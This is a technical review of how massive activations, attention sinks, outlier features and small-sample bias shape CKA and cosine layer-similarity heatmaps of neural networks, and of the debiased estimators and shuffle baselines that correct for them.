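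Some bright regions in image networks may have a different origin. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) examined several architectures and found that the early layers produce most of the separation between classes, while the representations in the later layers remain similar to one another by CKA. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the later layers still moved the images of each class progressively closer to their common centre. Such a change would barely affect CKA if the distances between classes already made up most of the variance. In that case the bright region would reflect most of the images, and leaving out a few should not remove it.

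The test requires only a trained network and a ranking of the images along the first component. The results so far come mainly from large networks and small datasets. Nguyen and colleagues defend this choice with the example of medical imaging, where data are expensive. They say that language models, whose training data are far larger and more varied, need further study.

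## Language models: outlier dimensions and tokens with extreme norms

In image networks, researchers had to search for the images that dominated a layer, and these differed between random seeds. In a language model, the dominant input is usually easy to find because it is the first token of the text. Its vector has extreme values in a few features, called massive activations, which persist through most of the model's depth. The first token is usually also an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention sublayer) divides a fixed total of attention among the current token and the earlier ones.

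An outlier dimension is a feature whose values are far larger than those of the other features, sometimes for every token. A feature that is large for all tokens mainly distorts heatmaps based on cosine similarity, while a single token with an extreme norm mainly distorts those based on CKA.

### How the first token becomes extreme

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so for this token the attention sublayer reduces to a fixed linear map. In every text, that map turns the token's vector towards the same direction, $s$. An early feed-forward sublayer (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. For a few features $k$, its output is approximately

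$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\,\cos^2(s,\tilde h).$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, which has length $\sqrt d$ in a model with $d$ features, and $s$ has length 1. The constant $\lambda_k$ is unusually large for these features. With 4,096 features, an input in a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096 with $s$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. An input whose cosine with $s$ is 0.9 gives an output about 3,300 times as large. Because the same direction triggers all of these features, they become extreme together and in nearly fixed ratios.

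In seven models, 98.4% to 99.9% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so at later positions. The main exceptions are full stops and newlines. In the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, so attention processes them much like a first token.

Later layers normalize their input before using it. When a vector has a few huge values, normalization shrinks the others to almost nothing, so the next attention sublayer receives nearly identical vectors for extreme tokens. Attention heads can use this constant vector as a default place to send attention. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B was similarly constant. From layer 7 onwards, it barely changed between layers or between inputs from different tasks. Qwen3-4B adds no special start token, so a start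 token's embedding cannot be the cause.

### From an early layer to the last few

In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, one or two early layers add the extreme values, skip connections carry them forward, and one or more late layers cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. Each layer in between usually contributes values to these features that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than those already there.

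| Model | Layers | Extreme values appear in layer | Extreme values disappear in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

These ranges are wider than many published blocks. If the first token alone produced the block in a CKA heatmap of Llama 2 7B, the bright square would cover the states after layers 2 to 30, which is almost the whole map. The square that Nicolini found in Qwen3.6-27B starts at about layer 17 of 64. A first token whose norm was extreme over a similarly wide range would not explain why that square starts there.

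Some models have additional transitions. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens that become attention sinks only in the middle layers. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the feed-forward sublayer of layer 22 turned these tokens' vectors to point in almost exactly the same direction as the start token's. If the vectors' norms also grow sharply at that layer, a CKA heatmap could have an extra edge there.

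Hybrid models, which use full attention in only some layers, have a different pattern. Their other layers use linear attention, which needs less compute and keeps a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at every token. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the extreme values peak immediately before each full-attention layer. In one 1.3-billion-parameter design, the values fell to 18% of their peak height between peaks when one layer in twelve used full attention, but only to 78% when one in three did. Twelve public models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family, showed the same pattern. A CKA heatmap that includes the sink token could therefore show stripes or a row of small blocks, spaced according to the architecture. Su and colleagues measured activation sizes, so this consequence for heatmaps is an inference.

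### Why one long vector forces a dominant direction

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a token with a huge norm must give the representation matrix one dominant singular value. The square of the largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the most that the rows' squared projections onto any single direction can add up to. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between the other tokens and the first, weighted by their squared norms. Then

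$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R .$$

To prove this, we project every token onto the direction of the first one. The first token contributes all of $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so the best direction must give a total of at least $M + \alpha R$.

The squared norms add up to $M+R$, so the first direction's share of the total is at least $(c+\alpha)/(c+1)$, where $c = M/R$. In the earlier example of 512 tokens, where one token has 100 times the norm of each of the others, this share is at least 95% even if $\alpha$ is 0.

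Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of direction $j$. Entropy is 0 when one direction has the entire share and 9 bits when 512 directions have equal shares. In the example, the limit is about 0.7 bits. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as the others, the limit drops to about 0.01 bits.

The theorem uses raw activations, but the centering in CKA makes little difference for one extreme token. It also concerns one layer at a time, so extending it to heatmaps is an inference. Suppose the first principal component holds a share $p$ of the variance in each of two layers and separates the same token from the rest in both. The other terms in CKA's numerator cannot be negative, and the denominator is largest when all the remaining variance lies in one direction. It follows that

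$$\mathrm{CKA} \ge \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

A share of 0.9 guarantees a score of at least 0.988, and a share of 0.99 guarantees at least 0.9999. Layers with the same extreme token therefore score near 1 with one another, regardless of how the other tokens are arranged. They can score close to 0 with layers that lack it, as the earlier single-outlier calculation showed.

### Measurements and an ablation in Llama 3 8B

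Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the start token's norm, the entropy and the sink rate at every layer of six models, ranging from Pythia 410M to Llama 3 8B, on about 7,500 school maths problems. The sink rate is the fraction of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. When the start token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, entropy fell below 0.5 bits and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. Changes in norm from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in sink rate.

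Code, ordinary prose and harder maths problems gave similar curves. Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B did too, although these three were run on only one problem. In Pythia models, the pattern appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Gemma 7B reached the same imbalance differently. Its start token had a large norm from the beginning, and the norms of the other tokens shrank and later grew again.

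To test causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only what the first layer's feed-forward sublayer adds to the start token in Llama 3 8B.

| Measurement | Normal model | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | falls to 0.02 bits | stays at 0.4–0.5 bits |
| Sink rate | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |
| Start token's norm relative to other tokens | 100 to 1,000 times | within 2 times |

Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage. Removing one stage restored part of the entropy, and removing all of them restored the rest. In some models, the attention sinks remained even though the entropy recovered. Massive activations reduce entropy as a matter of arithmetic, but their link with sinks depends on what the attention heads have learned.

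The same ablation could also test whether a block in a CKA heatmap comes from the start token. If it does, the block should disappear in the altered Llama 3 8B, but if it reflects the other tokens, it should remain. Entropy and sink rate cannot distinguish these cases because neither compares one layer with another.

### Which tokens the sample contains

Measurements in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) appear to contradict the result for Llama 3. Li and Subramani counted the principal components needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance in each layer of various models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again at the very end. In Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, it declined smoothly. The largest activation was about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues,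 by contrast, found very large start-token activations in almost every layer of Llama 3 8B.

The choice of tokens probably explains the disagreement. Li and Subramani ran whole sentences through each model but recorded only the words they wanted to classify, using the last piece of any word that the tokenizer had split. Llama 3's tokenizer normally puts a special start token in first position, and because that token is not a word, its vector would never enter the sample. Qwen models add no start token, so the first word of the sentence takes that position and can be sampled. Llama 3 8B does produce massive activations, since Sun and colleagues found that 99.8% of its vocabulary triggers them in first position.

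The start token affects massive activations in other models too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) ran a short text through Gemma models with and without it. Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models had massive activations only when the start token was present. Three Gemma 3 models had them either way, but they were much smaller without it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding a start token left the extreme values at the same positions in Llama 2 but moved some of them to the new token in Mixtral 8x7B. Whether a CKA heatmap of Gemma 2 has a block may therefore depend on whether the tokenizer is set to add a start token.

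Many heatmaps use one vector per text, the average over its tokens. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2 and Phi-3, such averages gave a cosine of about 1.000 between any two words, even random pairs, until the first position was left out.

CKA is less vulnerable here because centering removes a vector that all texts share, but it cannot remove the whole effect when texts differ in length. A first token with norm 1,000 contributes a vector of norm 20 to the average of a 50-token text and one of norm 10 to the average of a 100-token text. The first principal component might then mainly reflect text length, and it would be similar across all layers with the extreme token. Using only the last token of each text avoids the first position, but a final full stop may also have an extreme norm in some models.

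### Features that are large for every token

Researchers knew about outlier dimensions before they studied massive activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined these features, which they called rogue dimensions, in the older transformers BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per feature, so they could calculate how much each feature contributes. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one of the 768 features contributed over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia.

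Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether such features determine which tokens look similar. In layer 11 of BERT, they removed the feature that contributed most to the cosine and computed all the cosines again. The new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. But when they set features to zero one at a time, the features that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

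They recommend standardization, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. They tested it on similarities between tokens in the same layer, but each cell of a cosine heatmap is computed with the same sum. A feature that is equally large for every token raises the cosine between layers but leaves CKA unchanged, as the shared offset described earlier does.

An extreme first token, by contrast, can determine nearly the whole CKA score but has little effect on a cosine averaged over tokens, since it contributes only one part in 2,048 in a text of 2,048 tokens. A block that appears under both measures therefore needs more than one of these explanations, unless the extreme feature also varies strongly between tokens.

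### Heatmaps recomputed without the extreme values

In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) tested the effect of a single feature on heatmaps. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture but generates text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. They computed the cosine between layers for each token in 128 texts of 2,048 tokens and averaged the results. Almost all of LLaDA's layers were very similar, and early layers more than 15 layers apart were nearly identical.

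In LLaDA, feature 3848 had very large values at every position through the first half of the network. When Conzelmann and colleagues set it to zero in the similarity calculation, much of the similarity disappeared. The remaining similarity was still higher than in Llama, so this feature explains only part of LLaDA's block. Removing the largest feature from Llama hardly changed its heatmap.

That last result does not show that CKA heatmaps of Llama are free of measurement artifacts. Llama's extreme values occur at a few positions, and averaging over tokens gives those positions very little weight. LLaDA's feature acts more like a constant added to every token, and cosine heatmaps are most misleading in that case.

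In *LastOPD* (September 2026), Yang, Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the internal states of the larger Qwen3-4B. To find which layers correspond, they computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, on tokens from 200 texts. The heatmap had a large middle block with an average CKA of 0.98, although the small model scored 24% on a maths test and the large one 83%. CKA scores within the block barely differed from one pair of layers to another. Layers 1 to 15 of the small model all had their best match in layer 6 of the large one.

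Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of features with the largest average size, 20 of 2,048 in the small model and 25 of 2,560 in the large one. The best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth. The correspondence was still poor, since no layer of the small model had its best match in layers 16 to 26 of the large one. Removing the same features also lowered a related cosine score, which compares the two models after a linear map between their feature spaces, from 0.88 to 0.29.

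This is good evidence that about two dozen features can strongly affect a CKA map of current language models. It is only indirect evidence about the usual heatmap, which compares layers within one network, because this map compares two models. Skip connections also make layers within a network similar, so more of a block might remain after the features are removed. The features also carried some useful information, since the small model's final maths score fell from 11% to 6% when Yang and colleagues left them out of the imitation target, although training on internal states alone was already failing.

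Removing features is also different from removing the first token. *OrthoRank* comes closest to comparing heatmaps with and without that token. Its cosine heatmaps show a bright square for the first token and a diagonal band for an ordinary one. The square was uniform only in Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-13B, the layers after the fourth formed several groups, with scores close to 1 within each group and around 0.8 between groups.

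A direct test for CKA, which requires no training, would be to compute one model's heatmap with and without the first token position. GPT-2's two heatmaps should differ greatly, because its dominant component almost vanishes without that position, as described earlier.

### A phase of processing or a by-product

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the layers with massive activations as a real phase of computation. In their Mix-Compress-Refine account, roughly the first 20% of layers mix information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, massive activations compress the representation and attention sinks limit further mixing. A head that sends its attention to the sink adds almost nothing to the current token, because the vector it reads from the sink is close to zero. In the last layers, token norms become more equal and heads attend to particular nearby tokens.

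Some of their evidence does not depend on the start token's norm. They scored how widely each token spreads its attention, and this score fell abruptly from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations worked best between 25% and 75% of the depth, while next-token predictions kept improving until the end.

The evidence for compression is weaker. The entropy is computed from a matrix that includes the start token, and the theorem guarantees a low value even if the other tokens keep all their variety. Li and Subramani's smooth curves for words in Llama 3 suggest that those tokens do not collapse sharply at mid-depth. Task accuracy also does not follow the proposed boundaries closely. On multiple-choice questions, it was mostly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth, well inside the middle phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues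 hypothesize that feed-forward sublayers need several layers to process the compressed signal.

Sun and colleagues reach a different view of massive activations from experiments that trained models without them. The experiments used Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and changed only the normalization.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
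|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each sublayer | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each sublayer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but input normalization only for attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function applied to each feature separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The models without the largest activations predicted text at least as well, and their attention sinks remained. Sun and colleagues conclude that extreme activations and sinks occur together because of common design choices, and that language modelling requires neither. They also added gates that adjust each head's output according to the current token. The gates removed the extreme activations and most or all of the sinks, with little effect on perplexity.

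Other experiments show that trained models can depend heavily on these values. Setting feature 3848 to zero during generation cut LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of maths problems from 83% to 0 and made it repeat the same word. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 4 points when Conzelmann and colleagues removed its largest feature. When Su and colleagues deleted only the four largest values at the input to each full-attention layer in hybrid models, average accuracy fell by 22% to 64% relative to normal. Shi and colleagues tried a milder intervention, masking some of the strongly amplified features at the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, and its scores on five tests rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

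These findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. A trained model's later layers have adapted to the extreme values, so deleting those values damages the model, but a model trained under a different design can learn to work without them. Deletion tests therefore cannot show that language models in general need massive activations.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tried to test that stronger claim with an architecture that has two residual streams, one that layers can overwrite and a protected one from which the model reads its answer. If massive activations exist only because a single stream has to serve both purposes, they should not form in the protected stream. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, an outlier concentrated on the start token still formed there. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream made the outlier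 more persistent across layers.

Vemula takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function, but copying may explain much of the result. The protected stream receives its content from the other stream through a map that starts out as a plain copy, and the outlier appeared in the same feature of both. In the same experiments, normalizing the queries and keys in an ordinary 290-million-parameter model cut the ratio of the largest feature to the median from 28 to 7, with almost no change in perplexity. This supports the view that training can suppress the outlier with little loss in performance.

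The layers where massive activations appear and disappear are real transitions in the network, and the fall in the attention-spread score suggests that the treatment of other tokens also changes near the layer where the activations appear. The models that Sun and colleagues trained could separate this change from the effect of the massive activations, because they keep attention sinks but lack the largest activations. If ordinary tokens in these models still go through three phases, those phases do not depend on an extreme first token, and a heatmap should show them without one.

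## Debiased estimators, chance baselines and alternative measures

Extreme tokens raise CKA because their activations are large, but a small sample raises it even when no activation is unusual. For example, linear CKA is about 0.89 between two matrices of independent random numbers with 512 rows and 4,096 columns each. Corrections for this small-sample error work well, but they do not remove the effect of dominant inputs.

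### Why unrelated layers score above zero

The excess comes from comparing each input with itself. Suppose layers X and Y have $p_1$ and $p_2$ features, and all activations are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix $K$ of X is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves. This is a sum of $p_1$ squares, so it is about $p_1$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $p_1$ products of independent numbers, so it has mean 0 and variance $p_1$.

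To get CKA, we multiply matching cells of $K$ and $L$ and add. The $n$ diagonal cells are positive in both matrices and contribute about $np_1p_2$. The other cells average out to 0 because the layers are unrelated. In the denominator, the squared cells of $K$ add up to about $np_1^2$ on the diagonal and $n^2p_1$ elsewhere, or $np_1(n+p_1)$ in all. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_1\,p_2}{(n+p_1)(n+p_2)}} .$$

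*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same formula for the limit of many inputs and features. When the widths are equal, the formula reduces to $p/(n+p)$.

| Inputs | Features per layer | Score of unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,096 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 40,960 | 4,096 | 0.09 |
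| 2,048 | 512 | 0.20 |

The last row matches the floor of about 0.20 that *TextNCA* reports for random pairs at 2,048 tokens.

Real activations vary along far fewer directions than they have features, so their floor is usually lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact version for any two layers once someone has shuffled the inputs of one of them. Every row of a centered Gram matrix adds up to 0, so the cells off the diagonal add up to minus the diagonal's sum, $\mathrm{tr}\,K$. After a random shuffle, the diagonal cells contribute $\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L/n$ to the numerator on average, and the other cells contribute $\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L/(n(n-1))$. The two add up to $\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L/(n-1)$, and dividing by the norms gives

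$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)\,\mathrm{PR}(Y)}}{n-1},$$

where PR is the participation ratio, the estimate of effective dimension from the theorem on moved inputs. The Gaussian layers in the first row of the table have a participation ratio of about 455, and 455/511 is again 0.89. Two layers with a participation ratio of 20 would score only 0.04.

This bias alone can produce a block, for example when a heatmap is computed from 512 tokens and the middle layers have a participation ratio of 300, while the layers before and after them have a ratio of 30.

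| Pair of layers | Expected score after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Both in the middle | 0.59 |
| One in the middle, one outside | 0.19 |
| Both outside | 0.06 |

The result is a bright square over the layers with the most dimensions, even though the shuffle has destroyed every real relation. TabPFN-3 has roughly this profile, with high dimension in the middle layers, where Gong and colleagues found a block. With few inputs and the ordinary estimator, that high dimension would not be independent support for the block. However, their cosine heatmaps also show the block, and cosines do not have this bias.

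The bias also raises the scores of layers that really are related. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that for two Gaussian layers that share part of their signal, with a fixed number of inputs, CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value $c$. The argument above gives about $(p+nc)/(p+n)$ for their example. At 512 tokens and 4,096 features, a true score of 0.25 becomes 0.92 and a true score of 0.9 becomes 0.99. Large differences between layers then appear in the heatmap as slight differences in brightness.

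### Leaving out the self-comparisons

The standard remedy drops the diagonal. Song, Smola and colleagues (2012), in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization*, derived an estimator of HSIC that is unbiased, meaning that its average over random samples of inputs equals the true value. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the Gram matrices before centering, with every diagonal cell set to 0, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Then

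$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term multiplies matching cells as before. The other two have the effect of centering, without using the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses this estimate for all three HSIC values in the usual ratio. Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in a later version of their 2019 paper.

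The debiased score can be negative, and it is erratic with very few inputs. In the four-input example, debiased CKA between X and Y is 1, compared with 0.857 for the ordinary version, and between X and W it is −1 instead of 0. The ordinary score describes those four inputs exactly, while the debiased score estimates its value over all possible inputs, and four are far too few for that. Shi, Han and colleagues prove that after shuffling, debiased CKA has mean 0 and mean square $2/(n(n-3))$. The typical size of a chance score is therefore 0.7 for 4 inputs, 0.014 for 100 and 0.003 for 512, regardless of the number of features.

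In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested ordinary and debiased CKA on unrelated random data. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had the same number of rows but between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, from 0.07 to 0.71 according to the chance formula, and would approach 1 if both matrices became very wide. Debiased CKA stayed near 0 throughout.

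They then compared layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Using functional MRI data for 720 images, they paired each layer with the real recordings, the same recordings in shuffled order, and random numbers. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the real order than for the shuffled one. For magnetic recordings (MEG) covering 1,854 images, the two scores did not differ. Debiased CKA was about 0 for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for the real MRI data. It also showed a known pattern that ordinary CKA had not, in which early visual areas most resemble early network layers and later areas most resemble later layers.

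By the exact shuffling formula, the expected ordinary score after a shuffle depends only on the number of inputs and the two effective dimensions. This is a simpler explanation of the score for shuffled recordings than Murphy and colleagues' suggestion that it reflects a general structure shared by all responses of that kind. Random numbers have more effective dimensions than brain responses, which would explain why they scored even higher than the shuffled recordings.

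### When the features are a sample too

A heatmap normally uses every feature of a layer. Neuroscientists rarely have that option, because electrodes reach only some of the neurons in a region, and in that case debiased CKA comes out too low. The HSIC of a region with itself still compares each neuron with itself, which inflates the denominator. Chun and colleagues show that the expected score is roughly

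$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_1-1}{q_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_2-1}{q_2}\right)}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the full population and $q$ the number of recorded neurons. Two perfectly aligned populations with a participation ratio of 300 and 200 recorded neurons each would score about 0.40.

Their own estimator skips every term in which the same neuron appears twice. To test it, they split the electrodes in one visual area of a monkey into two sets, which should have a true score of 1. The new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the ordinary and debiased scores were far lower and depended on the number of electrodes. They also point out that debiased CKA gives 0 in the earlier tests on random matrices, for any number of features, because the true value is 0. Those tests therefore do not show that it is safe to sample features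 when layers are related.

Researchers who keep a random subset of a layer's channels to save memory face the same problem. When all features are recorded, the correction estimates a different quantity. In the earlier example, two unrelated Gaussian layers with as many inputs as features scored 0.5. If the features are treated as fixed, the correct score is 0, so 0.5 is too high. Xiong and colleagues point out that if the features are instead samples from infinite populations, both populations place every input equally far from every other. The correct score is then 1, so 0.5 is too low. Someone comparing the layers of one trained network usually wants to treat the features as fixed.

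### Shuffling as a baseline

Debiasing requires a formula for each measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any of them. First compute the score $s$ for the true pairing. Then shuffle the rows of one matrix, recompute, and repeat about 200 times. Let $\tau$ be the value that only 5% of the resulting scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

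If unrelated layers typically reach a similarity of 0.89, the method lowers an observed 0.95 to 0.55 and leaves a perfect 1 unchanged. For linear CKA, it closely matched the debiased estimator in simulations with 1,024 inputs. It takes about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card, so the 2,016 pairs in a 64-layer heatmap would take about 40 seconds.

The procedure also yields a p-value, but this is little help in interpreting a heatmap, because practically every cell will score above chance. Two layers of one network process the same inputs, and in a transformer the skip connections carry one layer's state into the next. Even separate vision and language models scored above chance in all 204 pairs tested. $\tau$ is more useful because it shows how much of the heatmap's colour scale could be due to chance alone.

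Choosing the best of many layer pairs adds a second upward bias. Studies often summarize two models by the highest score anywhere in their layer-by-layer map, which is similar to picking the brightest square out of a heatmap. Deeper models offer more chances for a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole selection for every shuffle, applying the same shuffle to all layers, and compare the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima.

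They applied this to the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

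They conclude that the models converge on which inputs are neighbours and that there is little evidence of convergence in overall geometry.

*From Plato to Aristotle* questions the second half of that conclusion. Under the exact formula, the chance level of ordinary CKA grows with a layer's effective dimension. The threshold for a maximum over layers therefore depends on the layers with the highest effective dimension, which need not be those with the highest real similarity. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. At a fixed depth, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families.

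Calibration changed the trends of debiased CKA by at most 0.06 within these families, as expected for a score whose chance level is already 0. This seems inconsistent with the fall to −0.01 in the table, although the two papers computed the trend differently, one within families and the other across all model pairs. For heatmaps, publishing the shuffled map beside the real one is safer because readers can then see which layers have a high chance level.

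### No unbiased estimator of CKA

The CKA estimator is more accurately called "debiased" than "unbiased". Each of the three HSIC estimates is unbiased, but CKA divides one by the square root of the product of the other two, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues proved in November 2026 that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in general.

Their proof uses a small family of examples. Every feature of the first system is the same function of the input, $\varphi_1$. Each feature of the second system is $\varphi_1$ with probability $p$ and otherwise an unrelated function, $\varphi_2$. The true CKA is then

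$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}} .$$

The only information about $p$ in the data is how many of the second system's $N$ recorded features are $\varphi_1$. That count follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$. The true CKA is not a polynomial, because of the square root, so no estimator's average can equal it over any range of $p$.

The proof relies on sampling features, so it does not directly cover a heatmap that uses all of them. The ratio still causes some bias in that case, but Chun and colleagues found this bias much smaller than the errors from sampling inputs and features. Averaging the HSIC values over batches before dividing also shrinks it in inverse proportion to the number of batches.

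Xiong and colleagues study a distance that avoids the division altogether. Their centered kernel distance (CKD) satisfies

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = s_{KK} + s_{LL} - 2\,s_{KL},$$

with the same three HSIC terms as CKA, here at their true values. Sums of unbiased estimates are unbiased, so $\mathrm{CKD}^2$ has an unbiased estimator. Write $\epsilon$ for one over the number of inputs plus one over each number of recorded features. The estimator's variance is at most a constant times $\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2$. The bound does not get worse when the inputs are more complex, and it suggests recording about as many inputs as features.

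However, the distance depends on scale. Doubling all of a layer's activations leaves its CKA with the original at 1, but multiplies the Gram matrix by 4, so $\mathrm{CKD}^2$ between the two versions is nine times the layer's own HSIC. In Gemma 2 27B, where the average norm grows about 46-fold from first layer to last, a CKD heatmap would mainly show differences in norm. Extreme activations are at least as much of a problem for CKD as for CKA, because the same Gram matrix entries enter the sum. They also loosen the guaranteed bound, because its constant depends on the fourth power of the activations. Xiong and colleagues recommend using several measures together and do not present CKD as a better measure.

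### Dominant inputs after debiasing

Nguyen and colleagues found the blocks in image networks using the unbiased HSIC estimator, as Chun and colleagues also note, so debiasing does not remove them. An example with 512 tokens in two layers shows when debiasing helps and when it fails. Most of the tokens have length 1 and are arranged in unrelated ways in the two layers. One or two have length 100 in both layers and point in a direction that the other tokens do not use.

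| Long tokens in the sample | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| One | above 0.999 | about 0 |
| Two, pointing the same way | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Debiasing deletes the diagonal cells, including the one where a single long token puts its 10,000. Two long tokens that point the same way also put 10,000 in the off-diagonal cell where they meet, which debiasing keeps. Debiasing can therefore remove the effect of a lone outlier but not that of a group pointing the same way.

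If 1% of images are dominant, each batch of 256 that Nguyen and colleagues used contains two or three of them on average. Similarly, the first tokens of different texts have nearly the same vector in a language model. A block caused by first tokens therefore remains after debiasing in a heatmap made from many texts, but might disappear in one made from a single text, provided no full stop or newline also has an extreme vector. The estimator is working as intended in both cases. Dominant inputs that recur are part of the population of inputs, and an unbiased estimate has to count them.

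Subtracting a shuffled baseline doesn't remove this dominance either. A layer with one dominant direction has a participation ratio close to 1, so its chance level at 512 tokens is about 0.002, and subtracting that from a similarity of 0.999 barely changes it.

A more restricted shuffle could work better. The guarantee of Gröger and colleagues assumes that any input can be swapped with any other, and they advise shuffling only within groups when this assumption fails. It fails here because first tokens are not interchangeable with later ones. If a researcher shuffles the texts but keeps every token at its position, first tokens are still compared with first tokens, so a score that comes from them stays near 1 after the shuffle. The calibrated score would then fall towards 0, showing that the first tokens had produced the original score.

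### Regressing out the inputs

Two layers may also look alike because both preserve similarities that the inputs had from the start. Two photographs of the sea have similar pixels, and even layers with random weights tend to keep them close. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct for this with a regression. They compute a similarity matrix $K_0$ from the raw inputs, find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits a layer's Gram matrix, and subtract it:

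$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0 .$$

CKA then compares what is left of each layer. They report that the adjusted score is better at detecting networks that function alike.

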